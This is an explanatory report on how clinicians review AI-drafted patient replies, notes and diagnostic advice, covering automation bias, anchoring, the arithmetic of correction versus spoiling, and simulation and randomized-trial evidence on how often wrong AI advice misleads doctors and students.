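# Clinician Oversight of AI-Generated Medical Advice: Error Detection, Correction and the Limits of Human Review

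## What clinician review is and how its success is measured

In clinician review of AI-generated medical advice, a doctor, nurse or pharmacist reads a draft written by a language model, changes it where necessary, and approves or rejects it before anyone acts on it. Language models are programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict the next word, so they can produce fluent medical prose whether or not its content is right. American hospitals were trying them in their electronic record systems by mid-2023.

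The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) describes a shift in the clinician's role from decision-maker to reviewer. Clinicians who once made a diagnosis or wrote a letter now decide whether to accept, reject or revise the model's version, and theirs is the last check before it reaches the patient. This arrangement assumes that people review well and consistently, which AHRQ warns is not always true. The person who signs the text is still generally responsible for it.

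### Kinds of draft

A drafted reply answers a message that a patient sent through a portal, the website or app clinics use to correspond with patients. The clinician can check the draft against the message and the medical record.

A drafted diagnosis and plan lists possible causes of a patient's complaint and proposes tests or treatment. In an illustrative case from AHRQ, a scan shows scarring in the left atrium of a patient's heart, and the physician asks a language model how that finding affects the choice between ablation (destroying the tissue that causes an abnormal rhythm) and drugs. Often nobody sends or files this kind of draft. The clinician uses it to make a decision, so an error in it can affect the patient's treatment without appearing in any signed text.

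A drafted visit note comes from an ambient scribe, software that listens to the consultation. *For the record* (O´Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of 57 studies, describes the steps. A microphone captures the conversation, speech recognition transcribes it, and a language model condenses the transcript into a note. The clinician then reviews and approves the note, and the final version goes into the record. Because the clinician was in the room, they can check the draft against memory, but their memory of the visit becomes less reliable as they see more patients that day.

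### One drafted reply, from inbox to patient

A hypothetical 70-year-old woman with a sore knee writes to ask whether she can take ibuprofen. A cardiologist has put her on a blood thinner, and the two drugs together can cause serious bleeding. Her last clinic note is about a rash and does not list her drugs.

*Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* (Garcia, Ma and colleagues, 2024) describes how Stanford Health Care used AI to draft replies to patients' messages in a pilot in the summer of 2023. The hospital sent each message to Epic, which makes its record software. One model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, sorted the message into one of four categories: general, results, medications or paperwork. Each category had its own prompt (the instructions and data given to a model), which contained the patient's message, the last clinic note and selected fields from the record,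 such as name, age, department and allergies. A second model, GPT-4, then drafted the reply. Newer models have long since surpassed both, but the steps still serve as a template.

Review begins when the clinician opens the message and sees the draft, with the option to start from it or from a blank reply. For the woman with the sore knee, the clinician has to read her question and the draft, then check the draft against her medication list. If the draft recommends ibuprofen, the clinician has to replace that advice, perhaps with paracetamol and a note about bleeding. The clinician approves the reply by sending it. A clinician who chooses the blank reply rejects the draft, but has already had the chance to read it.

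Stanford's software logged these actions. Garcia and colleagues defined read time as the interval between the last viewing of the message and the click on a reply option, and write time as the interval from that click to sending. Neither interval shows whether the clinician made the comparison. For example, read time can be the same whether a clinician spends ninety seconds in the medication list or on the phone.

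### False statements, omissions and advice that does not fit

Some errors are false statements. *Is AI turning you from physician to proofreader?* (Bala, 2026), a commentary by an analyst in the medical billing business, recounts several from a pilot of an ambient scribe at the University of California, Davis. One note recorded diabetes in a woman who did not have it, and another included an instruction to start aspirin that nobody had prescribed. O'Kane and colleagues cite a transcription test in which an instruction to wear an orthodontic facemask for at least 16 hours a day was transcribed as at least ten minutes. A reader can catch such errors by checking each sentence against what they know or can look up.

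Advice can also be sound in general but wrong for a particular patient. Ibuprofen is a reasonable suggestion for a sore knee, and every sentence of the reply to the invented patient might be acceptable in a textbook. The advice is wrong because of a fact outside the draft, and models have often had little access to such facts. Lee, Richards and colleagues (2025), in *Use of a Medical Communication Framework*, examined 201 drafted replies from a pilot at Ohio State University. For general questions, the model received the patient's preferred name, pharmacy, age, allergies and future appointments, but no medication list. More recently, Sarah Preum and fellow researchers at Dartmouth analyzed more than 146,000 primary care portal conversations. The AI drafts often missed clinical context, according to Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026). Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes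 Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) adds that the drafts introduced errors and superfluous details, which left physicians with more editing.

A harmful omission is the absence of something the patient or the next clinician needs, such as a warning to go to the emergency department if a symptom worsens. O'Kane and colleagues explain that reviewers find omissions particularly hard to identify because they must recognize what is absent, whereas a false statement is visible on the screen. To find an omission, a reviewer has to work out independently what the text should contain and then check the draft against that, which is much of the work the draft was supposed to save.

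Omissions are also common. O'Kane and colleagues report hallucinations (content with no basis in the source) in 1.47% of note sentences and omissions in 3.45% of transcript sentences. However, 44% of the hallucinations were major, meaning they could have changed diagnosis or management if left uncorrected, compared with 16.7% of the omissions. The rates of major errors were therefore much closer, at about 0.65% of note sentences for hallucinations and 0.58% of transcript sentences for omissions. Lee and colleagues found a comparable pattern in replies. Among 56 drafts to general messages that gave inadequate information, 34 failed to address what the patient wanted to know, 21 were inaccurate about how the clinic worked, and 11 were simply wrong. A draft could fall into more than one category.

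Deciding what counts as an error takes judgment. In *Use of a Medical Communication Framework*, two physicians coded the drafts and reached only moderate agreement (a Cohen's kappa of 0.55 to 0.59, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). They also worked without the patients' charts, so they could not have caught the ibuprofen error. Omissions are also hard to judge, because a good note leaves things out on purpose. An audit of 50 drafts in *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* found six omissions. Of the 36 notes that six physicians had written by hand for the same cases, 21 lacked the item missing from the draft, which suggests that most of those physicians had not thought it worth recording. The Davis pilot, published as *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, addressed this by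 having physicians rate each error from 0 to 5 for the harm it could do if left uncorrected.

### Automation bias and anchoring

Concerns about how well people supervise machines are older than language models. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is about industrial process control, where computers had taken over routine operation and left the human operator responsible for abnormal conditions. Bainbridge argued that automation could expand the operator's problems instead of removing them, because stepping in during a crisis takes more skill than routine work, while the operator gets less practice. She also drew on watchkeeping experiments from around 1950 to conclude that even highly motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention to a source on which very little happens (passage reproduced in the blog summary *Ironies of automation*, 2020).

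The best-known failure is automation bias, a term from aviation psychology. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues define it as the errors that follow when people use automated cues as a shortcut instead of looking for information and thinking it through. They divide these into commission errors, in which a person follows a wrong cue, and omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the machine gave no cue. An omission error is the person's lapse, not a gap in the text, but the two can occur together. If a reply lacks a needed warning and a clinician approves it because nothing in the reply brought the warning to mind, the clinician has made an omission error.

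In a flight-simulator experiment that Aviation Today (2000) describes, Linda Skitka and colleagues divided 80 student volunteers into a group that flew with a computerized aid and a group that relied on instruments alone. The students with the aid had far lower response rates. *Automation* reports that, when identical events were compared with and without a decision aid, the omission errors arose from the aid's presence. This is evidence against the explanation that the volunteers were careless and would have missed the same events anyway. The aid also modestly improved performance on the events where it worked properly.

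The same pattern appears in medicine. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* tested software that warns prescribers about dangerous orders. Correct warnings cut prescribing errors by 58.8%, and incorrect support raised them by 86.6%. When the software failed to warn, participants missed 28.7% more errors than people without it. *Black Box Warning*, a paper on language models in infectious disease consultations, cites a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's mistaken electrocardiogram diagnosis of atrial fibrillation (an irregular heart rhythm) in a quarter of cases.

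Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to the first answer one has seen. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described it in 1974. A colleague's guess or the clinician's own first impression can be the anchor, as can a machine's answer. When clinicians review AI drafts, anchoring and automation bias act together but call for different remedies. A clinician who entirely distrusts the software may avoid automation bias but still fail to think of a rarer diagnosis after reading a plausible one. AHRQ calls this narrowing functional fixedness. Warnings that the model makes mistakes address clinicians' trust in it, but clinicians still remember the answer they read.

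### Why people miss rare errors more often

Reviewers get worse at catching errors as the drafts improve, because they find errors less often. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* says people are least likely to catch a system's mistakes when it has generally been reliable, when they have several tasks at once, and when their shift is nearly over. These conditions are normal in a clinic that uses a good model.

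People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* summarizes a laboratory study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues in which people looked for a target that was present in 50%, 10% or 1% of trials. They missed 7%, 16% and 30% of the targets respectively. Experts show the effect too. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 cases with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of a hospital's breast screening service. They spread the cases over nine months so that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half showed cancer. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers in the clinic than in that session.

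One explanation is that searchers who seldom find anything quit sooner and inspect less of the display, as described in *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance*. This fits the reading of drafts better than the older watchkeeping experiments do. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* notes that those experiments used signals that appeared briefly and vanished, while a screening image stays in view until the expert moves on. A draft also stays in view, so the clinician decides when to stop, and a long run of sound drafts is a reason to stop early. Still, these experiments used images, and applying their miss rates to prose would be a guess.

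### The arithmetic of review

Three quantities determine whether review reduces the number of erroneous texts patients receive. Let p be the share of drafts that contain an error, c the correction rate (the share of erroneous drafts that review fully corrects), and s the spoiling rate (the share of correct drafts to which review adds an error). Clinicians spoil a draft when, for instance, they delete a necessary warning they consider clutter or replace a correct dose with one they misremember.

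After review, the erroneous texts are those that were wrong and stayed wrong, p(1 − c), plus those that were right and became wrong, (1 − p)s:

error rate after review = p(1 − c) + (1 − p)s

In an invented example, 10% of drafts contain an error, and the reviewer corrects 30% of those but introduces errors into 1% of the correct drafts. The error rate after review is 0.10 × 0.70 + 0.90 × 0.01 = 0.079, or 7.9%. If a better model makes errors in only 1% of drafts, the same reviewer raises the error rate from 1% to about 1.7% (0.01 × 0.70 + 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0169). The table shows this reviewer's results per 1,000 drafts.

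| Draft error rate | Erroneous before review | Corrected | Spoiled | Erroneous after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 30 | 9 | 79 |
| 5% | 50 | 15 | 9.5 | 44.5 |
| 1% | 10 | 3 | 9.9 | 16.9 |

The number of spoiled drafts hardly moves, because nearly all drafts are correct in every row, while the number of corrections shrinks with the supply of errors. Review lowers the error rate when p(1 − c) + (1 − p)s < p. Subtracting p(1 − c) from both sides leaves the condition

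pc > (1 − p)s

Solving for p gives p > s/(c + s), which for this reviewer is about 3.2%. Below that draft error rate, approving all drafts unread would leave fewer errors than reviewing them. c probably falls as errors become rarer, which would raise the break-even point. If the reviewer corrected only 15% of errors, it would be 6.25%.

In practice, p depends on which errors are counted and whether they are counted per sentence or per note. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey of British general practitioners, 44% of those who used ambient scribes reported finding errors in 10 to 30% of the documentation. Bala reports that 94.7% of notes in the Davis pilot had no serious errors, which puts p for serious errors near 5%. If 1.47% of sentences contain a hallucination and hallucinations occur independently, a 30-sentence note has a 36% chance of containing at least one.

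The formula also weights all errors equally, though they are seldom equally harmful. If a missed error does ten times the harm of a typical spoiled draft, corrections should count ten times as much. The condition then becomes 10pc > (1 − p)s, and the hypothetical reviewer does more good than harm even at p = 1%. A clinician who makes a correct sentence vague but catches one dangerous dose in a hundred notes may be well worth having. The correction rate, c, depends on both noticing errors and repairing them. A reviewer who notices 50% of errors and properly repairs 60% of those has a c of 30%.

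### How researchers study review

In simulations, researchers put known errors into drafts and count how many of them reviewers fix. This measures c directly, but it measures s only if the set includes correct drafts and someone grades the edits to them. The errors also usually have to be more frequent than in a clinic, which may make reviewers look better than they would in practice. Randomized trials assign clinicians to receive correct advice, wrong advice or none, usually on vignettes (written patient cases), to isolate how the advice affects their decisions. Interface studies vary how people edit and approve a draft, and can compare speed and corrections between versions of the screen. Tests on models alone measure p, or how well a model repairs its own text, and don't involve clinicians. Most of the 35 studies of drafted replies in *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through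 patient portals* used simulated or de-identified messages, and a minority were live pilots. Before-and-after comparisons set the raw output beside the version that a clinician approved, but a pair of overall error rates cannot separate c from s. For example, a fall from 10% to 7.9% fits a reviewer who corrects 30% of errors and spoils 1% of correct drafts, or one who corrects 21% and spoils none. Clinic records cover real work at scale. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), for instance, traced 75 professionals' use of drafts through audit logs, but a log of clicks and edits doesn't record which errors the drafts contained.

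## Simulations in which physicians review drafted replies containing errors

Researchers need drafts with known errors to measure how often physicians correct them. Biro and colleagues used such drafts in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, which appeared in the journal npj Digital Medicine in April 2025. They recruited 20 practicing primary care physicians in the Baltimore-Washington area, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. Each physician received 18 patient messages with AI-generated drafts, edited the drafts as they saw fit and "sent" the replies to fictitious patients. Four of the drafts contained a significant error.

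### Four errors, twenty physicians

One draft had a typo in a drug name, and another gave outdated guidance on COVID-19 vaccination. A third failed to treat a patient's signs of a possible blood clot as urgent. The fourth offered generic advice about stomach viruses for a child with textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes in which a lack of insulin causes acids to build up in the blood.

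epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) divides the errors into objective inaccuracies and potentially harmful omissions. A physician can catch the typo by reading closely, and the vaccination error by knowing the current guidance. The clot and the ketoacidosis are probably harder to catch, as omissions generally are.

PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* explains that the researchers checked whether each physician's edits had removed the error before the reply went out. This method scores the finished message, not what the physician noticed. A physician who sensed a problem with the clot reply but added only a vague suggestion to call the office could still count as having missed it.

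Between 13 and 15 of the 20 physicians (65% to 75%) failed to address each error sufficiently. Only five flagged the ketoacidosis. One physician corrected all four errors. On average, the physicians missed 66.6% of the erroneous drafts, so the correction rate, c, was about one third, close to the 30% assumed in the invented example above.

Between 35% and 45% of the physicians (seven to nine people) sent the erroneous drafts unedited. Since 13 to 15 missed each error, between four and eight must have edited the draft but left the error in. A log showing that a clinician edited a draft is therefore weak evidence that the clinician corrected its errors.

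With so few participants, the percentages are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval is about 43% to 82% for 13 misses out of 20, and about 53% to 89% for 15 misses. These intervals overlap too much to tell whether the omissions were harder to catch than the inaccuracies. Four errors are also a small sample of the mistakes a model can make.

The main outcome covered only the erroneous drafts, so it does not measure the spoiling rate, s. Each physician corrected about 1.3 of the four errors on average. If all errors count equally, review would have done net harm only if each physician had introduced errors into more than about 1.3 of the 14 other drafts on average, a spoiling rate above about 9.5%. That seems unlikely, so review probably reduced errors in this set, but it left most of them uncorrected.

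### How safe the drafts felt

After the task, 95% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were helpful, 90% that they were trustworthy, 80% that they reduced cognitive workload, 75% that they were safe to use and 70% that they were accurate. Nineteen of the 20 physicians had let at least one error through, so at least 14 of the 15 who considered the drafts safe must have done so.

These answers do not strictly contradict the results, since most of the drafts were sound and a physician may have meant that drafts are safe if a doctor checks them. But that safety depends on the checking, and the physicians missed two-thirds of the errors. A physician who overlooks a blood clot in a simulation has no sick patient to reveal the mistake, while in a clinic the consequences may appear days later, when a different doctor is seeing the patient.

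Biro and colleagues suggest that the drafts' general reliability may have lowered the physicians' vigilance, which fits the research on rare errors. Medical Economics reports that they also point to automation bias, functional fixedness, burnout and confirmation bias (here, assuming that the draft matches one's own view). Their design cannot separate these causes. It also had no group that answered the same messages without drafts, and some physicians might have given outdated vaccination advice or missed the ketoacidosis on their own.

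*Trusted but Not Fully Verified* (Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 126 physicians, residents, nurses and public health specialists at a Romanian university hospital. Fifty-six of them used tools such as ChatGPT for clinical documents at least weekly, and these users reported verifying an average of 70.3% of outputs line by line. Those who trusted the tools more reported verifying a smaller share (a Spearman correlation of −0.31, where −1 is a perfect inverse ranking and 0 is no relationship). Thirty-six of the 56 had encountered an error that could have affected a patient's diagnosis, treatment, follow-up or safety.

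People may overstate how carefully they check, so 70% could be too high. The correlation also does not show the direction of causation. Trust may make people check less, or people who check more may find more errors and lose trust.

### Replies written with and without a draft

*The effect of using a large language model* (Chen, Guevara and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier simulation, conducted in 2023 at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, that does compare unaided replies with edited drafts. GPT-4 generated 100 scenarios in which a patient with cancer asks about a symptom, and an oncologist edited them to make them realistic. GPT-4 separately drafted a reply to each question.

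Six radiation oncologists first answered messages as they normally would. In a second stage, they edited drafted replies until they considered them acceptable to send. Each physician evaluated 26 of the 100 scenarios, for a total of 156 assessments. Two physicians saw each of 56 scenarios, and one saw each of the other 44. The researchers did not tell the physicians the source of the messages.

Physicians judged that the draft posed a risk of severe harm in 11 of the 156 assessments (7.1%) and a risk of death in one (0.6%). Most of the harmful drafts were wrong about how urgent the situation was or failed to convey it, the same type of failure as in Biro's clot and ketoacidosis drafts. TechTarget's *Gen AI patient portal messages OK, but need human review* reports that the physicians considered the drafts safe in 82.1% of cases and saw no need to edit them in 58%.

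The physicians who edited the drafts also rated how dangerous they were, so the 7.1% harm figure leaves out any danger they overlooked. Chen and colleagues do not report how many dangerous drafts the physicians repaired, so their results do not provide a correction rate.

The main finding was that the replies physicians edited from drafts resembled the drafts more than they resembled replies written by hand. Two other physicians sorted the content of all the replies into ten categories, such as telling the patient to come in urgently or explaining how to manage a symptom at home. The edited replies did not differ detectably from the drafts in their mix of content (p = 0.81) but differed sharply from the handwritten replies (p < 0.0001). The edited replies averaged 160 words, compared with 169 for the drafts and 34 for the handwritten replies.

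Chen and colleagues suggest that the physicians may have adopted the model's assessment instead of using the draft to phrase their own. A more benign reading is that busy doctors write 34 words because they lack time for more, and are glad to keep a good explanation when they are given one. There is still some reason for concern, because the drafts were less likely than the replies physicians wrote themselves to tell patients to come in for evaluation or to say what the clinician would do next. If the edited replies also lacked those instructions, as their overall resemblance to the drafts suggests, the physicians left out advice they would have given unaided.

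Physicians also agreed more on clinical content when they edited drafts, with a mean Cohen's kappa of 0.52, compared with 0.10 for replies they wrote themselves. More consistent advice may benefit patients, but physicians who start from the same draft can also agree on its mistakes, so a second reviewer who reads that draft is less useful.

The study was small, and because everyone wrote by hand first, practice or fatigue could have affected the second stage. The test found no significant difference between the texts (p = 0.81), but this does not show that they were equivalent.

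### Later evidence from notes and summaries

*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* later reported that physicians also stayed close to the draft when editing hospital documents. Six emergency physicians in Seoul wrote discharge notes for 50 cases by hand, took an hour's break, and then edited AI drafts for the same cases. On ROUGE-L, a measure of textual overlap that runs from 0 to 1, the edited notes scored an average of 0.83 against the drafts and 0.69 against the notes written by hand. One physician's edited notes were about as close to the handwritten versions as to the drafts.

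The Seoul physicians did better than Biro's at removing a false statement. One draft recorded a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied, and five of the six physicians took this out, while the least experienced left it in. This 83% correction rate is based on a single error. The physicians had also written up the same case themselves earlier that day, which gave them an advantage over a clinician who first learns of a case from a draft.

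Editing may also have made some notes slightly worse. Three other emergency physicians, who did not know which version they were reading, rated the unedited drafts higher than the edited notes for completeness (4.34 against 4.23 out of 5) and correctness (4.45 against 4.38). The edited notes were more concise. The differences in completeness and correctness were small, and they were no longer statistically significant when the researchers counted only each rater's first reading of a case. The raters also agreed poorly on correctness.

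*Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025) examined summaries of 100 general medicine admissions at NYU Langone Health in New York. Residents edited a smaller share of the AI-generated summaries than of the physician-written ones, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*. The attending physicians, senior doctors who reviewed the notes, flagged more inaccuracies in those that had started as AI drafts, so the lighter editing did not mean that the AI drafts were more accurate.

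Review can work much better than this. O'Kane and colleagues cite a study of notes produced by speech recognition in which human review reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. If review introduced no new errors, it corrected about 88% of the original ones. But speech recognition often produces words that make no sense in context, which readers can spot without knowing the case. A fluent reply about a stomach virus contains no such clue. Errors were also common in the speech-recognition notes, so reviewers had reason to expect them.

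*Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety* tested how well pharmacists found prescribing errors in 91 scenarios, with or without help from a language model. With help, they found 61% of the errors, and their accuracy on errors that could cause serious harm was 1.5 times what they achieved alone. Because the errors were in prescriptions rather than AI drafts, the result provides little evidence about automation bias, but it does show that trained checkers miss many errors even with a model's help.

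### From simulated replies to real ones

Biro and colleagues chose to include errors in 22% of their drafts, so their results cannot show how often real drafts are wrong. In *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025), physicians flagged at least one error in 57 of 100 AI-drafted portal messages, but the errors included problems with clinic workflow as well as clinical mistakes. *Beyond accuracy and time saved* reports that in the ambient scribe pilot at Davis, about 5% of notes had a serious error, 18% had an omission and 11.5% had a hallucination. The same review cites a sample of 11 rehabilitation discharge summaries, nine of which had at least one error that a therapist needed to check.

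These numbers measure different things in different documents, so none can simply replace the 22%. Physicians might catch a smaller share of serious errors in a real inbox if such errors are rarer there than in Biro's set.

Familiarity with the patient could have the opposite effect. A family doctor may remember that a child's sibling has diabetes, or know that a patient had surgery last week and is at risk of a clot. The doctor can also open the record, call the patient, or ignore the draft. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* reports that clinicians in a Dutch hospital rollout started from a blank reply for 42% of the messages they sent. A simulation that asks participants to edit every draft cannot show which drafts they would have discarded.

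### Do volunteers take less care?

More than half of Biro's participants edited each erroneous draft, but several of those edits left the error in place. Some physicians therefore missed errors even while working on the text, though others may well have skimmed because no patient could be harmed in a simulation.

Experiments with a comparison condition are a better test of whether carelessness explains the misses. The flight simulations described above suggest that it is not the whole explanation. *Augmentation or erosion* describes similar evidence from a mammography simulation, in which radiologists rated far fewer images correctly when the supposed AI suggestion was wrong than when it was right. Low effort may add to the misses in such experiments, but the advice itself clearly has an effect.

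Defenders of the simulations reply that volunteers also have an easier job, with no waiting patients and no phone calls between messages. *LLM-Generated Lay-Language Protocols for Molecular Tumor Board Patients* asserts that reviewers perform worse under real workflow pressure, but does not test this. Simulations also vary widely in pace. The Seoul physicians took a median of 32 seconds to finish an assisted note, while clinicians in a simulation cited by O´Kane and colleagues spent a mean of 4.5 minutes editing each draft.

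The breast screening study by Evans and colleagues is the closest evidence on the direction of the bias. The radiologists did worse in the clinic, where they had real patients to protect, than in the test session, although the study is better evidence about the effect of rarity than about the effect of effort. A similar study of drafted replies would add a few known errors to a clinician's ordinary inbox over several months, and a colleague would stop any dangerous reply before a patient could read it.

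## Randomized trials in which the AI's diagnostic advice is wrong

Every physician in Biro's simulation saw the same flawed drafts, so the results could not show how well physicians would have done with sound ones. Randomized trials of diagnostic advice allow that comparison because researchers randomly assign participants to receive correct or wrong advice on the same cases. In most of these trials, participants give a diagnosis rather than edit a text.

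### Forty-four trained physicians in Pakistan

Qazi and colleagues ran a trial of this kind between June 20 and August 15, 2025, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. They recruited 44 physicians from several medical institutions in Pakistan, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training in what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to judge a model's output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes, in person or over a video call.

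For each vignette, the physicians could consult conventional reference sources and a recommendation from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since surpassed. Twenty-two physicians received the six recommendations as GPT-4o wrote them. For the other 22, the researchers inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. Reading the advice was optional, and about 70% of each group consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician, which summarizes research for doctors.

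The trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (Akhtar and colleagues, 2025), describes the scoring. For each vignette, a physician named three likely diagnoses and listed the findings for and against each. The physician then chose a leading diagnosis and proposed up to three next steps.

| Part of the answer | Points |
|---|---|
| Each plausible diagnosis | 1 |
| Supporting findings; opposing findings | 1 if partly correct, 2 if completely correct |
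| Leading diagnosis | 1 if reasonable, 2 if the most correct |
| Next steps | 1 if partly correct, 2 if completely correct |

Three physicians marked the answers without knowing which advice each participant had received, and the researchers converted the points to a percentage. A participant could therefore score fairly well despite ranking the wrong disease first, or lose points for giving poor evidence for the right one.

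Physicians who received unaltered AI advice scored an average of 84.9%, and those who received flawed advice scored 73.3%. The preprint reports an adjusted difference of 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% with flawed advice, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6).

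These averages cover all six vignettes, but only three contained inserted errors. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases without errors, the entire unadjusted gap of 14.4 points in leading-diagnosis accuracy came from the three flawed cases, where it would be about 29 points. The flawed group would then still have ranked the right disease first in roughly 62% of the flawed cases, assuming those cases were no harder than the rest. Some of these correct diagnoses probably came from physicians who never looked at the advice. If the 30% who did not consult it were unaffected, the gap in the flawed cases would be about 41 points among those who did.

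The trial had no group that worked without AI, so it cannot show how much worse physicians given flawed recommendations did than they would have done alone. Even a physician who ignored a flawed recommendation would be at a disadvantage to one who had a correct recommendation to use. Qazi and colleagues attribute the 14-point decline to automation bias, but it may combine the harm of being misled with the loss of useful help.

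The trial also had no untrained group, so although it shows that 20 hours of training did not make physicians immune to wrong advice, it cannot show whether the training reduced the damage. Training may still help people use good advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites recent work suggesting that doctors gain more from a model when they also receive AI-literacy training. A follow-up trial tested whether a nudge could make trained physicians check the AI's advice more closely.

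### Correct and misleading explanations for medical students

In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 111 medical students to three groups of 37. One group received no AI-generated explanations, one received correct ones and one received misleading ones. The students had finished their foundational courses but had not begun their main clinical rotations. They answered 25 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing examination.

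The correct and misleading explanations were similar in length and format. Solan (2026) writes in *Study*, a news report on the trial, that the researchers designed the misleading ones to be plausible, often by using accurate premises to support a false conclusion. Students answered 21% of questions correctly with no explanation, 23% with correct explanations, and 9% with misleading ones. Misleading explanations cut the odds of a correct answer to about 0.36 times the odds with no explanation, while the small gain from correct explanations was not statistically significant.

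Each misleading explanation promoted a particular incorrect option. That option made up 70% of the wrong answers among students who saw the explanations, compared with 25% among students who saw none. Its share of all answers was 64% with the explanations and about 20% without them. Students who would otherwise have been right account for 12 percentage points of that 44-point difference. The other 32 points came from students who would have chosen a different wrong answer, so accuracy alone understates how strongly the explanations influenced the students.

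This makes it harder to understand why correct explanations raised accuracy by only two points. If the students had followed whatever they read, correct explanations should have raised accuracy by about as much as misleading ones raised the choice of the promoted option. The students had room to improve, since those without explanations got 79% of the questions wrong.

One possible reason is that students need some clinical knowledge to connect a correct explanation to the right option. Their unaided accuracy on the five-option questions was close to chance, so many may have lacked that knowledge. A misleading explanation built around one attractive option may require less knowledge to follow, and students who recognize its accurate premises may believe the conclusion because of them. The trial tested neither idea. The misleading explanations may also have pointed to an option more clearly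 than the correct ones did.

Both kinds of explanation made the students more confident. On a three-point scale, average confidence was 1.42 without explanations, 1.90 with correct ones and 1.92 with misleading ones. Students who received correct explanations were more confident when they were right than when they were wrong, but those who received misleading explanations were about equally confident either way. A rule such as "look it up if you feel unsure" would therefore have done little to help the misled students catch their mistakes.

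### Who is most easily misled

Experience only partly protected radiologists from wrong suggestions in the mammography simulation mentioned above, which Dratsch and colleagues ran before language models were in use. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion* reports that when the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

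A larger study of skin disease points to much stronger protection. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested 623 lay people, 153 primary care physicians and 320 medical students. The lay people judged whether a mole was harmless or a melanoma. The physicians and students had a harder task, naming up to three possible diagnoses from a photograph. Each participant saw 12 images with predictions from an image-recognition model. The model was wrong on two of the lay people's images and on an average of 2.5 of the physicians'. Some participants saw only the prediction and the model's confidence, while others also received a heat map, similar images or a written explanation from a language model.

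Wrong predictions lowered the lay people's accuracy by 14.6 points when shown alone and by 21.1 points when a language model explained them. Wrong predictions made almost no difference to the physicians' accuracy, whatever the type of explanation. In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe quotes Xu, who suggests that clinicians check the AI against a diagnosis they already have in mind, while non-experts use the explanation to form their initial opinion.

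However, wrong advice could have lowered the physicians' accuracy by at most 11.5 percentage points, because without AI their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time. The lay people started at about 70%. When a physician who would have missed the diagnosis anyway adopts the AI's wrong answer, measured accuracy doesn't fall. Similarly, most of the students whom Teng's explanations redirected would have been wrong anyway.

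The comparison between physicians and students avoids some of this difficulty because both groups did the same task. Xu and colleagues found that the students relied more on the AI, whether it was right or wrong. They called participants "deferential" if they answered correctly only on images that the AI also got right, and found more such participants among the students. But this measure also reflects skill, because a participant who knows little dermatology will usually answer incorrectly on the two or three images that the AI got wrong, even without looking at its prediction. The definition therefore partly explains why deferential participants also had lower unaided accuracy.

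Language-model explanations affected the physicians' confidence differently from that of Teng's students. The physicians' confidence tracked their accuracy better with the explanations (a correlation of 0.49, compared with 0.08 without AI), and the benefit persisted when the AI's prediction was wrong. Perhaps physicians know enough to notice when an explanation does not fit the picture, even if they cannot name the disease.

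Specialization matters as well as years in practice. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, researchers gave physicians a model's list of possible diagnoses for patients with rare blood diseases. The lists improved diagnostic performance among less experienced physicians but not among specialists, and biased lists greatly reduced the gains. This suggests that the doctors who could gain most from advice on an unfamiliar disease are also poorly placed to recognize when it is wrong.

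*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI recommendations lowered accuracy significantly below baseline. This is stronger evidence of harm than a comparison with people who received good advice. The review also reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong outputs more often.

Inexperienced people do not always defer to AI advice, though. *Awareness, attitudes, and utilization of large language models among healthcare students* describes a randomized trial by Kıyak and colleagues in which medical students received feedback labeled as coming from ChatGPT. The students moved from their first answers toward the advice significantly less than people usually do in such experiments. Committing to an answer before seeing the feedback and knowing its supposed source may both have made them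 more cautious.

### How wrong advice does its damage

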